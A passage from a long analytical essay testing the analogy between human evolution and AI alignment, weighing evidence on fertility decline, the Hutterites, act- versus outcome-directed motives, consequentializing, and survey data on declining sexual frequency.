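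Crook and Crook were more explicit about their aim in their study of Tibetan marriage, also from 1988. They started from the prediction that humans try, "consciously or unconsciously", to optimize their reproductive success, and they collected data on the children of Tibetan men who did and did not share a wife. They concluded that sharing a wife increases fitness in certain conditions that some Tibetans have faced. Symons noted that those conditions included farming estates, inheritance by the eldest son, monasteries, landlords and taxes. None of these had existed long enough to shape a psychological mechanism, and Crook and Crook did not suggest one.

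Symons is right that neither study reveals a motive. A Yanomamö man may want revenge or respect, and a Tibetan may want to keep the family farm in one piece, and either motive could result in children without anyone aiming to have them. But the fallback claim is only that people behaved as if they pursued fitness, whatever their motives, so Symons's point doesn't refute it. The Tibetan result even supports the claim a little, because if the custom increased fitness under landlords and tax collectors, people were behaving adaptively in circumstances they hadn't evolved to handle.

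Two customs are a small sample, and counterexamples are easy to find. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which devastated their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, for a supply that lasted 12 hours. The men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men had more trouble getting wives. The Efe were still foragers, with no cities or career ladders, yet a new drug was enough to make what they wanted differ from what would have increased their fitness.

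### The mismatch in richer societies

The later mismatch is much easier to see. During the *demographic transition*, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones, fertility fell from more than four children per woman to around two (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). It has since fallen further, to about 1.5 in rich countries. The world average is about 2.3, slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

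Low fertility alone need not be a mismatch, for the same reason that a long gap between births need not be. Evolutionary biologists were troubled by the relationship between wealth and number of children. In 1986 Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in countries that were going through the demographic transition, or had completed it, did not use their extra resources to have more children. If people behaved like fitness maximizers, those with the most resources to spend on children should have the most children.

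Part of Vining's pattern may come from pooling city and country people. City people tend to be richer and have fewer children, so a national sample can link wealth with small families even if richer women have more children within each place. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* separates the regions. Among Mongolian women past childbearing age, city women had the lowest reproductive success, but wealthier women had more reproductive success than poorer ones in every region. A pattern more like Vining's appeared after Mongolia liberalized its economy, so the link between wealth and children weakened within living memory, at least there.

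A defender of as-if maximizing can still argue that modern parents may have few children so that each will be rich, and that the rich children or grandchildren will eventually have larger families. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested a similar idea in a study of men in New Mexico between 1990 and 1993. Men with more children did have children with less education and lower incomes. But *When fecundity does not equal fitness* summarizes the study as finding no sign that the men's family sizes maximized fitness.

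Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used records of a large group of Swedes born during the demographic transition to trace their descendants over four generations. The descendants of small families did better at school, stayed in education longer and earned more. But there were fewer of them, and their wealth never led them to have enough children to make up the difference. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder add that low fertility had little effect on whether descendants survived. When nearly every child survives, having two children instead of four mainly halves the number of descendants.

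This is strong evidence against the idea that parents were playing a longer game, because a benefit would probably have appeared within four generations. It also fits Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder's view that modern parents behave as if investing ever more in each child will keep bringing benefits, and that they copy the families with the most prestige. In most past societies, a well-fed, skilled and respected child was more likely to survive and marry, so this effort was seldom wasted. A labour market that rewards education gives parents almost unlimited opportunities to invest more. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this among several evolutionary explanations, along with the simpler idea that selection never shaped people to choose a family size, which became apparent once they had contraception.

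Tooby and Cosmides also saw promise in an explanation proposed by Turke and Patricia Draper. A prosperous woman who lives far from her relatives may feel poorer than a woman with little money and a large family around her. When relatives were the main source of help, the number of them nearby was a sensible guide to how many children a woman could raise. If the mind still uses that guide, the prosperous woman will have fewer children than her income would allow. On any of these accounts, parents still want what earlier parents wanted, but acting on it now leads to fewer descendants.

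### The Hutterites

The Hutterites, a religious group who farm communally in North America, are the best evidence against the idea that people in rich countries would have large families if modern life didn't make it impossible. Tooby and Cosmides cite an average of more than ten children per Hutterite family, a figure that dates from around 1950. Hutterite families have become smaller since, but for years they were that large while their neighbours, who had access to the same medicine, had far fewer children.

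If couples have ten children who all survive and have as many children themselves, each generation is five times the size of the last, and 100 people have 62,500 descendants in the fourth generation. At 1.5 children per couple, about the rate in rich countries today, each generation is three quarters the size of the last, and 100 people have about 32. People trying to maximize their fitness who heard of the Hutterites would try to learn how they raised so many children.

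Tooby and Cosmides observe that hardly anyone cared about the Hutterites' high birth rates. The steps that lead to such rates are few and simple, yet nobody showed much interest in copying them, and a famous actress's unusually low neckline drew more attention. This indifference is better evidence that people don't pursue fitness than low birth rates are, because low birth rates could result from ignorance or poverty. People could learn about the Hutterites' example, and families of ordinary means could more or less afford to follow it. An outside couple would face higher costs because Hutterites share their property, which might explain why the couple stops at five children, but not why it is indifferent to the whole subject.

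The example also counts against crediting the Hutterites with fitness as a goal. Their religious teaching or communal support could each produce large families even if they thought no more about their genes than anyone else does. And the example shows that the modern mismatch has not been universal. Some people in a modern country kept having about as many children as they could because their customs still favored large families.

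### Eight billion people

On an opposing reading, human behavior never stopped matching fitness, because humans are doing extremely well by that standard. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures fitness by the number of copies of human genes. He argues that if a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He also argues that if intelligence commonly led animals to abandon reproduction, we might find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs that stopped breeding, but we don't. Cannell grants that many individuals fail to reproduce but thinks this is irrelevant at the level of the species.

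Tooby and Cosmides, who hold that people are not fitness maximizers, point out that the human population grew from five million to five billion in ten thousand years, and it has since passed eight billion. They accept that, if we judge only by the number of descendants, people since the invention of farming have on average behaved "overwhelmingly 'adaptively'".

But population growth combines the effects of hundreds or thousands of mechanisms, and a few very successful ones can hide the failure of the rest. Tooby and Cosmides attribute most, perhaps all, of the growth to better food production and to medicine and public health, which kept children alive until they could reproduce. Those gains were so large that the population could have multiplied even if most other human tendencies had stopped contributing to fitness. Competition for status cannot explain the growth, because one family rises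 in rank only if another falls.

The growth also required much less of people than it seems to. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations of 25 years each. To grow from five million to eight billion in that time, a population has to increase by a little under 2% per generation, or about 2.04 surviving children per woman on average. Foragers can grow much faster than that for a while. Blurton Jones (2024), in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology*, found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had about six births per woman and grew by roughly 1.5% a year in the late 20th century. At that rate a population multiplies a thousandfold in less than 500 years. Our ancestors didn't grow that fast, so deaths must have kept their numbers down, perhaps in occasional crashes. Because population size depends so heavily on death rates, it is a poor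 guide to how hard anyone was trying to have descendants.

A more basic objection is that selection favours variants that leave more copies than their rivals in the same population, whatever the total. If every family doubles in size, the population grows rapidly but no gene gains on any other. In a comment on Cannell's essay, TekhneMakre describes a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but makes everyone, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less with each additional copy. Suppose that couples without the gene raise 2.2 children when it is rare and 1.7 when it is common, and that carriers always raise 0.2 more. Selection favours the gene at every step, so it spreads until everyone has it. Each couple then raises 1.9 children, and the population shrinks.

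Cannell replies that such a gene may ruin the group that carries it, so that groups and species without it take over. This does happen, but TekhneMakre answers that far more selection happens between genes within a species than between groups or species. TekhneMakre's objection is stronger here. Cannell's score is a reasonable measure of how a species is doing, and it is evidence against the idea that intelligence leads straight to extinction. But it doesn't measure inclusive fitness, which compares variants within a population. By that measure, a prosperous couple who could raise six children and choose to have one are doing badly, however many other people there are.

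Even if Cannell were right that people's behavior never stopped matching fitness, this would not support the comparison, which requires that it stopped matching while people kept the same rules.

### Whether selection now favours wanting children

Some people expect the mismatch to correct itself, as contraception leaves reproduction increasingly to people who want children. Cannell mentions this as a last line of defence, because some people already consciously try to leave descendants, and their genes would become more common if the other motives failed too often.

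*Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* models the idea using quantitative genetics, the study of traits that many genes influence. In the models, something in the environment lowers fertility, which then recovers as the genes of more fertile people spread. The paper forecast that a recent upturn in births in the developed world was the start of a broad rise to above replacement level.

For example, if two of ten couples have no children, three have one, three have two and two have three, they have 15 children in total, or 1.5 per couple. But the average child in this group comes from a family of 2.2 children, because large families contribute more children and childless couples contribute none. If children inherited their parents' family size exactly, the next generation would average 2.2. If they inherit only a tenth of the 0.7 difference through their genes, the average rises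 by 0.07, and at that pace it takes about nine generations to get from 1.5 to 2.1. If they inherit three tenths, it takes about three generations.

The result therefore depends on how much of the variation is genetic, which a model has to assume. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, studied two centuries of Icelandic family trees and found that parents affected their children's fitness mainly through resources and care, not genes. Some inheritance is still possible, but we should be cautious about treating large families as evidence of genes for large families. Hutterite children, for example, grow up around large families and would learn to expect one whatever genes they had.

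The forecast has also failed so far, as birth rates in rich countries have since fallen rather than risen. This is weak evidence against the underlying idea, because genetic change takes generations and continuing cultural change could easily outweigh it. One commenter on Cannell's essay suspects that selection would have made people want more children long ago if it could easily have done so, and that what is spreading today is mostly culture.

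Selection for higher fertility would not necessarily make people want more descendants, either. Genes that made people marry younger or forget their contraceptives would spread just as well. If a strong, direct desire for many descendants did become common, people would be acquiring for the first time a goal that the comparison assumes they once had.

### What kind of loss the record supports

The Swedish and Mongolian data make it hard to deny that behaviour has changed. In many earlier societies, people who got more food, wealth and help generally raised more children, and women's bodies timed at least some births about as well as if the timing had been calculated to maximize fitness. In rich countries today, people have a great deal of wealth but leave very few descendants. If "loss" means that behaviour used to serve fitness better than it does now, there has been a loss.

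Even before the transition, however, people's behaviour only roughly matched what would maximize fitness. Ache women spaced their births more widely than the model predicted, and the Efe ruined their health for tobacco while still living as foragers. The phrase "as-if maximizing" overstates the match, though it fits the timing of first births better than it fits most decisions. None of these studies finds a motive that people had before the transition and lacked afterwards. In the best-supported explanations of small families, parents still pursue their children's success and their own standing, but the results are different. The record shows that people's behaviour lost an effect it once had on fitness.

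## Motives about acts, motives about outcomes, and where the sex drive falls

In the objection, the sex drive counts as a motive about acts. If it is instead a drive toward an outcome, then selection did give humans an outcome-directed drive, and we can ask how modern life has affected it. We need more exact definitions to settle which kind of motive it is.

Most philosophers who write about desire connect it with action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the simplest theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter without desiring to. Many philosophers therefore prefer to say that a person desires something if she is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring it about. If Janet wants a mango, for example, she is disposed to look in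 the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend if she believes that is likely to get her one. She may still do none of these things if she wants even more to stay on the sofa.

In these terms, an outcome-directed drive is a disposition of the careful kind, aimed at a state of the world that could come about in more than one way. An action-level motive is only a disposition to do or avoid a kind of act when the occasion arises. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) gives a strict definition of constraints in moral views. A view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits the act even when doing it once would prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. A person has the corresponding motive if she is still unwilling to do the act in such a case.

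Under these definitions, a motive can concern either acts or outcomes, and, separately, it can either impel or forbid. The urge to scratch an itch impels an act, and disgust at incest forbids one. Hunger impels a person toward an outcome, and the fear of death turns people away from one.

The comparison is between constraints, which forbid acts, and a supposed drive for fitness, which would impel people toward an outcome. The two therefore differ both in whether they forbid or impel and in whether they concern acts or outcomes. Even if the constraints had lasted and the drive had not, the reason might be that prohibitions are easy to obey. A person can refrain from incest and killing while doing something else, whereas raising ten children leaves time for little else. Prohibitions do sometimes conflict. Brown (2011) points out in *Consequentialize This* that a theory which absolutely forbids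 violating rights, and recognizes enough of them, may leave a person with no option that respects them all. But such situations are rare, whereas people constantly have to divide their time and money among competing goals.

### Three tests

One way to tell motives about outcomes from motives about acts is to offer the person another way to get the same result. Someone who wants a clean kitchen is pleased to find that a flatmate has cleaned it, but someone who wants to go for a run isn't satisfied to hear that the flatmate has been for one.

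Another test is whether the agent would do the act once to prevent several instances of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. He will break it if he wants as few broken promises as possible, but not if he has a constraint against breaking promises. For motives that push an agent to act, the equivalent test is whether the agent would give up one instance now to get several later.

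The remaining test is whether the agent devises new means. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander observes that evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

Psychologists use a related test on animals, which *Action Slips in Food Choices* describes as the standard way to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable to the rat, for instance by letting it eat its fill, and watches how often it presses when the lever no longer delivers anything. Because no food arrives, the rat cannot learn from pressing that it now values the food less. If it presses less, its behaviour must depend on a memory of what the lever used to produce, and if it presses as often as before, it is acting from habit.

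Contraception looks like the same experiment on people, since it takes away the babies and people go on having sex. This shows that their behaviour didn't depend on babies, but it doesn't show that sex is a habit with no goal. People may be having sex for another outcome, just as a rat might keep pressing a lever because the lever also switches on a pleasant light.

Ordinary observation and a little imagination are enough to apply the three tests to most familiar motives:

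| Motive | Accepts another route? | Trades one instance for several? | Devises new means? | Kind of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking | No | No | No | A reflex, hardly a motive |
| Hunger | Mostly: many foods will do | Sometimes: hungry farmers save seed for planting | Yes: traps, ovens, fridges | Drive toward a near outcome |
| Incest aversion | No: contraception would prevent unhealthy children, but the disgust remains | No: hardly anyone would sleep with a sibling to stop two other pairs | No: refraining is enough | Constraint |
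| Parental love | Mostly: parents are glad when a doctor cures their child | Yes: parents accept a painful injection to spare the child worse | Yes | Mostly outcome-directed |
| Wish for status | Mostly: hunting, money or poetry may do | Yes: people put up with years as a junior | Yes | Outcome-directed |
| Wish for grandchildren | Yes | Yes: parents may advise a daughter to wait until she can afford several children | Yes: matchmaking, offers of childcare | Drive toward a distant outcome |

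The wish for grandchildren is the clearest case of an outcome-directed drive, because people cannot produce a grandchild through their own acts alone. They can only help their children to have one or press them to.

Some of the other answers are less clear. A farmer may save seed because he fears next year's famine, even though hunger makes him want to eat it. The tests show what a person will do, which can depend on many motives at once. Parental love is also partly about acts, since a mother may want to comfort her child herself even if the nurse is better at it. A patient on a feeding tube may be well nourished and still long to eat. Hunger is therefore a drive toward eating rather than nutrition, much as the taste for sugar is a taste for sweetness.

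### Is the sex drive about an act?

People who treat the sex drive as a motive about acts usually start by pointing out that it doesn't depend on wanting children. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, so they wouldn't bother with it while using birth control. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren until they were ill enough themselves to be a net drain on the family, and would then kill themselves. In humans, by contrast, contraception doesn't frustrate sexual desire, and many couples are relieved to have no risk of pregnancy.

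Reproduction without sex doesn't satisfy the drive either. A man who donated to hundreds of sperm banks could have an enormous number of children and be just as sexually frustrated as before. Scott Alexander says that knowing why evolution gave him a sex drive doesn't make him want to reproduce instead. He does want children, because he likes them and feels some vague moral obligation, but he doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

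All this shows that the sex drive isn't directed at offspring, but it doesn't follow that the drive is directed at an act. The wish for a warm bed isn't directed at offspring either, and it is plainly a wish for an outcome.

Philosophers disagree about what sexual desire is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sex and Sexuality* (2018) reports that Alan Goldman defines it as a desire for contact with another person's body and for the pleasure this gives, while Igor Primoratz defines it as a desire for certain bodily pleasures. A pleasure is a state of the person who feels it, and several different acts can produce it. If people wanted only the sensation, they would accept any way of getting it, so these definitions support the view that the drive is about acts less than they may seem to.

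Rockney Jacobsen objects that people want more from sex than pleasure. If pleasure were all they wanted, they would be indifferent between the available ways of getting it, and their partners would be dispensable. On Thomas Nagel's account, partners aren't dispensable because one person desires another, wants the other to desire them back, and wants to be aroused by that desire. Part of what they want is therefore a state of the other person's mind, which they can encourage but can't perform as an act.

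Pornography is a natural experiment in whether substitutes can satisfy the sex drive. In *What can fetish research tell us*, Scott Alexander argues that people want genital friction together with attractive people and the emotions of complex relationships, and that masturbation, pictures and stories can supply these separately. He thinks the combination substitutes for sex "pretty well". *Human sexuality as test case for alignment* (2022), an essay on what AI designers could learn from puberty, describes the desire for sex as remarkably resilient to pornography that is now available everywhere. Both can be true if pornography relieves the desire temporarily without replacing what people want. The sex drive is harder to satisfy with substitutes than hunger is, but some substitutes do work.

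Jacobsen also mentions couples who have sex in order to have a baby. He counts this as sexual desire that isn't for pleasure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the couple's motive may be a nonsexual desire for a child, which can exist alongside a sexual one. The substitution test supports the encyclopedia's reading. Successful fertility treatment would satisfy the couple's wish for a baby but not their desire for each other. If one of them were secretly using contraception, sex would satisfy that desire without giving them the baby they wanted.

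### Is it about a near outcome?

The best reason to call the sex drive outcome-directed is how much people do to get sex. They earn money, travel, learn an instrument, and may court one person for years. They have invented perfume, dating apps and drugs for impotence. Many will turn down sex tonight to keep their chances with someone they like more. The drive therefore easily passes the test of devising new means, and often passes the test of giving up one instance for several.

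The way the drive develops also suggests that it specifies a target and leaves the means open. According to *Human sexuality as test case for alignment*, people want sex before they have had it, and even before they really know what it is, so they can't have acquired the desire by finding sex rewarding. Many still want it after bad first experiences. People also develop crushes on particular people without any specific experience teaching them to. But they have to learn the skills by practice. On the essay's account, this suggests that the drive contains much less information than the skills, which would help explain how genes can encode it so reliably.

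By contrast, Scott Alexander describes beetles whose females have red dots and whose males will try to mate with any object that has one. This is close to a pure action-level motive, in which a cue triggers an act. A male that sees no red dots doesn't try to improve his chances of mating.

Someone could reply that people are like beetles that can plan. Perhaps the human sex drive is also an urge to perform an act, and people use their general intelligence to court and save so that they can perform it. Similarly, a person with an itchy back may buy a back-scratcher, but nobody would conclude that itching is a drive toward an outcome.

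But planning changes the urge itself. Once a person is willing to do whatever she believes will get her back scratched, and is content for someone else to do the scratching, she meets the definition of wanting an outcome. In an animal that plans, a motive that impels an act tends to become a motive to bring about the circumstances for it. Constraints don't change in this way, because people need no special circumstances to refrain from something. This is another reason to treat the distinction between forbidding and impelling as separate from the distinction between acts and outcomes.

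The human sex drive is best described as a drive toward a near outcome that includes the person's own participation. The drive is still a proxy for fitness. A commenter on *human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment* objects to calling the drive a success for evolution, because it is an imperfect proxy and doesn't point at genetic fitness at all. The commenter is right, but a motive can have a target however far that target is from fitness.

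How we classify the sex drive affects what the objection proves. If the drive is about acts, the objection stands, because all the motives that survived were then about acts, some forbidding them and some prompting them, and the human record so far contains no outcome-directed drive to compare them with. Someone who hopes that motives about acts are especially durable could even count the sex drive as another supporting example.

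If the sex drive is directed at a near outcome, the comparison does have a second arm, contrary to the objection. But the comparison still fails, because that arm contains a drive that, by the objection's third premise, survived modern conditions along with the rules. The objection is therefore stronger without its claim that the sex drive is directed at acts. Its supporters probably included that claim to make the sex drive look as unlike a fitness drive as possible, but calling the sex drive a proxy already distinguishes the two.

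A defender of the comparison could narrow the claim to say that only drives toward distant outcomes fade. To support this, they would need an example of a distant outcome that selection made people want and that people later stopped wanting. Fitness isn't one, though grandchildren might be. But the wish for grandchildren seems always to have been moderate, and the example would work only if that wish had weakened.

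### From breathing to justice

The distinction between acts and outcomes is a matter of degree. In the discussion of Sotala's essay on evolution, one commenter arranges drives by how precisely they specify behaviour. Breathing and blinking are at the most precise end. It's hard to say whether they have a goal at all, unless the behaviour itself is the goal, in the sense that a cup has the "goal" of holding water. Altruism, the fear of death, and the desires for knowledge and justice are at the other end, because they specify almost nothing about what to do.

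The same curiosity may lead one person to test which plants are edible and another to launch a rocket. Selection could not have favoured rocketry directly, so it strengthened curiosity, and individual brains worked out how to act on it. The commenter's best example is the eradication of smallpox. For almost all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then very quickly people were manufacturing vaccines and setting up international bodies to do it. The commenter attributes the change to the curiosity, altruism and fear of death that people had always had, rather than to a new drive.

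Hunger and the sex drive fall somewhere between motives about acts and motives about outcomes. Each roughly fixes how a course of behavior should end but leaves the earlier steps open. The beetle's response to red dots is much closer to breathing.

The spectrum also suggests why someone might believe that rules last and drives don't, even if both last equally well. An unchanging motive near the breathing end produces the same behaviour in any environment, while one near the other end produces new behaviour whenever new means appear. A historian who recorded only behaviour would see a ban on incest persist for centuries while the pursuit of status changed from hunting to publishing, and might conclude that the rule was more durable. To compare them fairly, the historian would have to look at the motives.

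Constraints don't fit neatly anywhere on this spectrum, which works best for motives that push people to act. A prohibition on killing rules out one specific act and leaves everything else open, so people who obey it can lead very different lives.

### Whether every motive is about an outcome

A more radical worry is that every motive about acts may also be a motive about outcomes. For example, a person who refuses to kill could say that she wants a world in which she does not kill. If all motives about acts can be described this way, there are not two kinds of motive to compare.

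Moral philosophers have studied this move, which they call *consequentializing*. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that consequentialism gives the same verdicts as the rival. Brown quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the new version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an outcome, in this broad sense, as everything that would be the case if the person did the act, including the act itself. An act can therefore be its own aim, as when someone runs just to run.

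The obvious way to apply the recipe fails. Suppose Abe scores each outcome by counting broken promises, so that

*V* = −(*a* + *o*),

where *a* is the number that Abe breaks and *o* the number that other people break. If he keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs and the score is −2. If he breaks it, the score is −1. Abe should therefore break his promise, which is exactly what the constraint forbids. The philosopher Robert Nozick called the equivalent view about rights a "utilitarianism of rights", and objected that it would have a person violate one right whenever this would prevent two violations.

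Abe can repair the score by giving his own promises extra weight:

*V* = −(*wa* + *o*).

With *w* = 10, keeping his promise still scores −2 but breaking it now scores −10, so he keeps it. He would still break it to prevent eleven other broken promises. A constraint that holds however many violations breaking it would prevent needs an infinite weight, so *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* restates an absolute ban on lying as an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

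Even this isn't enough if the score covers Abe's whole life. Suppose that breaking one promise today would prevent him from breaking two next year. Breaking it would leave him with fewer broken promises overall, yet a strict constraint still forbids it, as it did for Carlsmith's honest speaker. To match the constraint, the score has to count only what Abe does now, so the "outcome" is that he himself does not do this particular act now.

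Brown argues that no single ranking of outcomes can do this for everyone. If only you violate a right in one world and only I do in another, the constraint requires me to choose the first and you to choose the second, so a shared ranking would have to place each world above the other. Brown concludes that such theories give each person a different thing to maximize. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends the opposite conclusion, that a consequentialism with the same aims for everyone can include constraints if it assesses states "in a first-personal guise". Both accounts must use the first person to include constraints.

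Dreier concludes from the recipe's success that a theory and its consequentialist version are the same view in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. But similar recipes work in other directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to restate utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize pleasure minus pain, as a theory about respect for humanity, by assuming that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximizes that balance. Similarly, we could restate the wish for grandchildren as an urge to perform the kinds of acts that lead to grandchildren. So the fact that we can redescribe motives gives us no reason to think that they are all really about outcomes, or that they are all really about acts.

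E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them. Some consequentialists reverse the explanation and hold that it is wrong for Abe to break his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. We can't tell which view is right from what a person does, since both predict the same choices, but the comparison with human evolution doesn't depend on the answer.

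It depends on differences that remain when a motive is redescribed. A restated motive has to produce the same choices as the original, so it must get the same results on the three tests. If I want it to be the case that I do not kill now, nobody else can achieve this for me, and I can't achieve it by killing one person to save two. I also need no money, allies or ingenuity, since I can achieve it by doing nothing. If I want nobody to be killed, I have a reason to train as a surgeon, campaign for a treaty or seize control of the police. We can describe both as wishes about outcomes, but only the second gives me a reason to gather power.

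The wish that I never kill anyone in my whole life falls between motives about acts and motives about outcomes. It gives me some reason to plan, for example by locking away my gun before I start drinking, but much less than the wish that nobody be killed does.

The sex drive is also about the person who has it. A man who wants sex wants to have it himself, and other people having it doesn't satisfy him. In this respect the drive is more like a constraint than like the wish for world peace. But unlike a constraint, it can't be satisfied by doing nothing. He needs somebody else to want him, and he can try many ways of bringing that about.

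## How the sex drive and the aversions to incest and killing fared

According to the comparison, the aversions to incest and killing survived modern conditions, and according to the objection, the sex drive did too. Either claim could be about the motive (the *mechanism*), the behaviour it produces (the *act*), or what that behaviour does to fitness (the *effect*). These do not always survive together. A Londoner with a terror of snakes still has the mechanism, but he almost never meets a snake to back away from, and the fear does nothing for his chances of leaving descendants. An act can also continue without its mechanism. If the council puts a fence round a snake pit, even people who have no fear of snakes stay out of it.

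For an aversion, the act is refraining from something, which is hard to score because people refrain from most things most of the time, for many reasons. We also know little about the past. The big surveys of sexual behaviour started around 1990, thirty years after the contraceptive pill went on sale, and nobody measured how medieval villagers felt about incest or murder. So the evidence mostly compares the present with the recent past, or one way of bringing up children with another.

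### How often people have sex

*Trends in Frequency of Sexual Activity and Number of Sexual Partners* (Ueda, Mercer and colleagues, 2020) tracks how often Americans aged 18 to 44 reported having sex between 2000 and 2018, using about 9,500 responses to the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of adults. Among men, the share who had gone a year without sex rose from 9.5% to 16.5%, and the share who had sex at least once a week fell from 60% to 47%. Among men under 25, the share who had gone a year without sex rose from 19% to 31%. Women as a whole changed little, though the share rose from 7% to nearly 13% among those aged 25 to 34.

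The decline has continued since. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Sex Recession* reports that in the same survey, 37% of adults under 65 had sex weekly in 2024, compared with 55% in 1990. Among people under 30, the share who had gone a year without sex doubled from 12% in 2010 to 24% in 2024. Stone, in *Sexless America*, found a similar rise in another American survey. Between 2013–15 and 2022–23, the share rose from 9% to 24% among men aged 22 to 34 and from 8% to 13% among women. Most of the increase came after the 2017–19 round, and Stone acknowledges that the pandemic or a change of method may have contributed.

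In Britain, adults under 45 reported having sex four times a month on average in 1990 and three times in 2010. The average fell to twice a month in the latest National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles (Natsal), which questioned about 6,700 people between 2022 and 2024, according to Willmoth (2026) in *Scientists have been studying Britons' sex lives for more than 30 years*. The researchers suggested that much of the decline comes from people aged 16 to 24, one in three of whom now say they have never had sex, up from one in five.

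This can't be the main reason. That age group covers nine of the 29 years from 16 to 44, so the change raises the share of people who have no sex by only about four percentage points, far too little to halve the average. People who do have sex must also be having it less often.

Some of the British decline may come from a change in how the survey recruited people. Earlier rounds used only face-to-face interviews. Light and Sadler (2026), in *Collecting national sexual health data in the post COVID-19 pandemic era*, give a response rate of 24% for people interviewers approached by address and an effective rate of about 6% for those from an existing panel. But *Historical Trends in Sexual Activity and Sexual Health in France (1992–2023)* reports a decline in France as well. Between 1992 and 2023, the share of women who had had intercourse in the past year fell from 86% to 78%, and the share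 of men from 92% to 82%.

Sex is less frequent than it was a generation ago, probably by a good deal, but it is far from disappearing. Willmoth reports that 77% of British people aged 16 to 59 had had sex in the past year.

### Whether desire has weakened

People could be having less sex because they want it less, because they have no partner, or because they have found substitutes. The surveys of how often people have sex don't measure how strongly they want it.

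One sign that desire has held up comes from earlier rounds of Natsal. *Changes in, and factors associated with, frequency of sex in Britain* (Wellings, Palmer and colleagues, 2019) compared how often people had sex with how often they would have liked to. According to ITV News' summary, *Fewer than half of Britons having sex at least once a week* (2019), people were having less sex while a growing proportion wanted more. We would not expect this if desire had simply faded. But whether people want more sex also depends on how much they already have. Someone whose ideal drops from five times a month to four, and whose sex life drops from five times to two, now wants more sex even though his desire is weaker. The figures also stop in 2012.

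A lack of partners explains much of the decline in sex. In the American data, the share of people under 30 who live with a partner fell from 42% to 32% between 2014 and 2024. Ueda and colleagues found that sexual inactivity rose from 16% to 24% among unmarried men but only from 0.4% to 1.7% among married men. Stone found that the share of men with exactly one partner in the past year fell sharply, while the share with many partners stayed the same. In France, too, the decline was much steeper for single people than for couples.

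A lack of partners doesn't explain the whole decline, because couples are also having less sex. Among married Americans, the share who have sex weekly fell from 59% in 1996–2008 to 49% in 2010–2024. Ueda and colleagues adjusted for the falling share of married men and found that the trend remained about as strong. A lack of partners may also partly reflect weaker desire, since someone who wants sex less will probably make less effort to find a partner.

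Pornography is the most obvious substitute for sex, but Ueda and colleagues found less sexual inactivity among people who used it. Men who had used pornography in the past year had half the odds of being sexually inactive that other men had, and women who had used it had less than a third of the odds of other women. This doesn't rule out substitution, because people with strong desires may seek out both. Natsal can't show a trend either, because its latest round was the first to study pornography use, according to CBS News' *Brits are having less sex, but watching a lot of porn* (2026).

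The pandemic provides better evidence of what people do when partners are hard to reach. *Longitudinal Assessment of Sexual Behavior and Relationship Quality* compares two British surveys from the pandemic's first year. In these surveys, about 90% of people reported some sexual activity in the previous four months, but only about 64% reported any with a partner, so roughly a quarter were sexually active only on their own or through a screen. The share who reported masturbating rose from 58% to 67% between surveys, while sex with partners hardly changed.

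The differences between countries also make a general weakening of desire less likely. In the United States, sexual inactivity rose more among young men than young women. In Britain, CBS News reports, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had never had sex rose from 18% to 38% among women and from 18% to 28% among men. These are different measures, but a biological change would have to affect mostly men in one country and mostly women in the other. A change in how young people meet and form couples could more easily produce this pattern. The sex drive has probably survived, although the evidence is indirect.

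### Acts per birth

Contraception has changed how often sex leads to pregnancy much more than it has changed sexual behavior. The United Nations estimates that about two thirds of women of childbearing age who are married or live with a partner use some form of it.

We can roughly estimate the difference by dividing the number of times a couple has sex by the number of births, in populations with and without much contraception. According to the magazine POZ, American adults reported having sex about 60 times a year between 1989 and 1994, which makes 1,500 times over 25 fertile years. We can then repeat the calculation for a couple who have sex twice a month, as the average British adult under 45 now does.

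| Acts per year | Births per woman | Acts in 25 years | Acts per birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 (Hutterites around 1950) | 1,500 | 150 |
| 60 | 6 (Hadza) | 1,500 | 250 |
| 60 | 1.5 (rich countries today) | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 24 | 1.5 (rich countries today) | 600 | 400 |

The calculation assumes an American rate of sex for the Hutterites and the Hadza, which may be wrong for both. Rates vary a lot, and *A Maltese Perspective of Sex* cites figures from three times a month in Britain to three or four times a week among men in Turkey. But at any given rate, a drop from six births to 1.5 means four times as many sex acts per birth.

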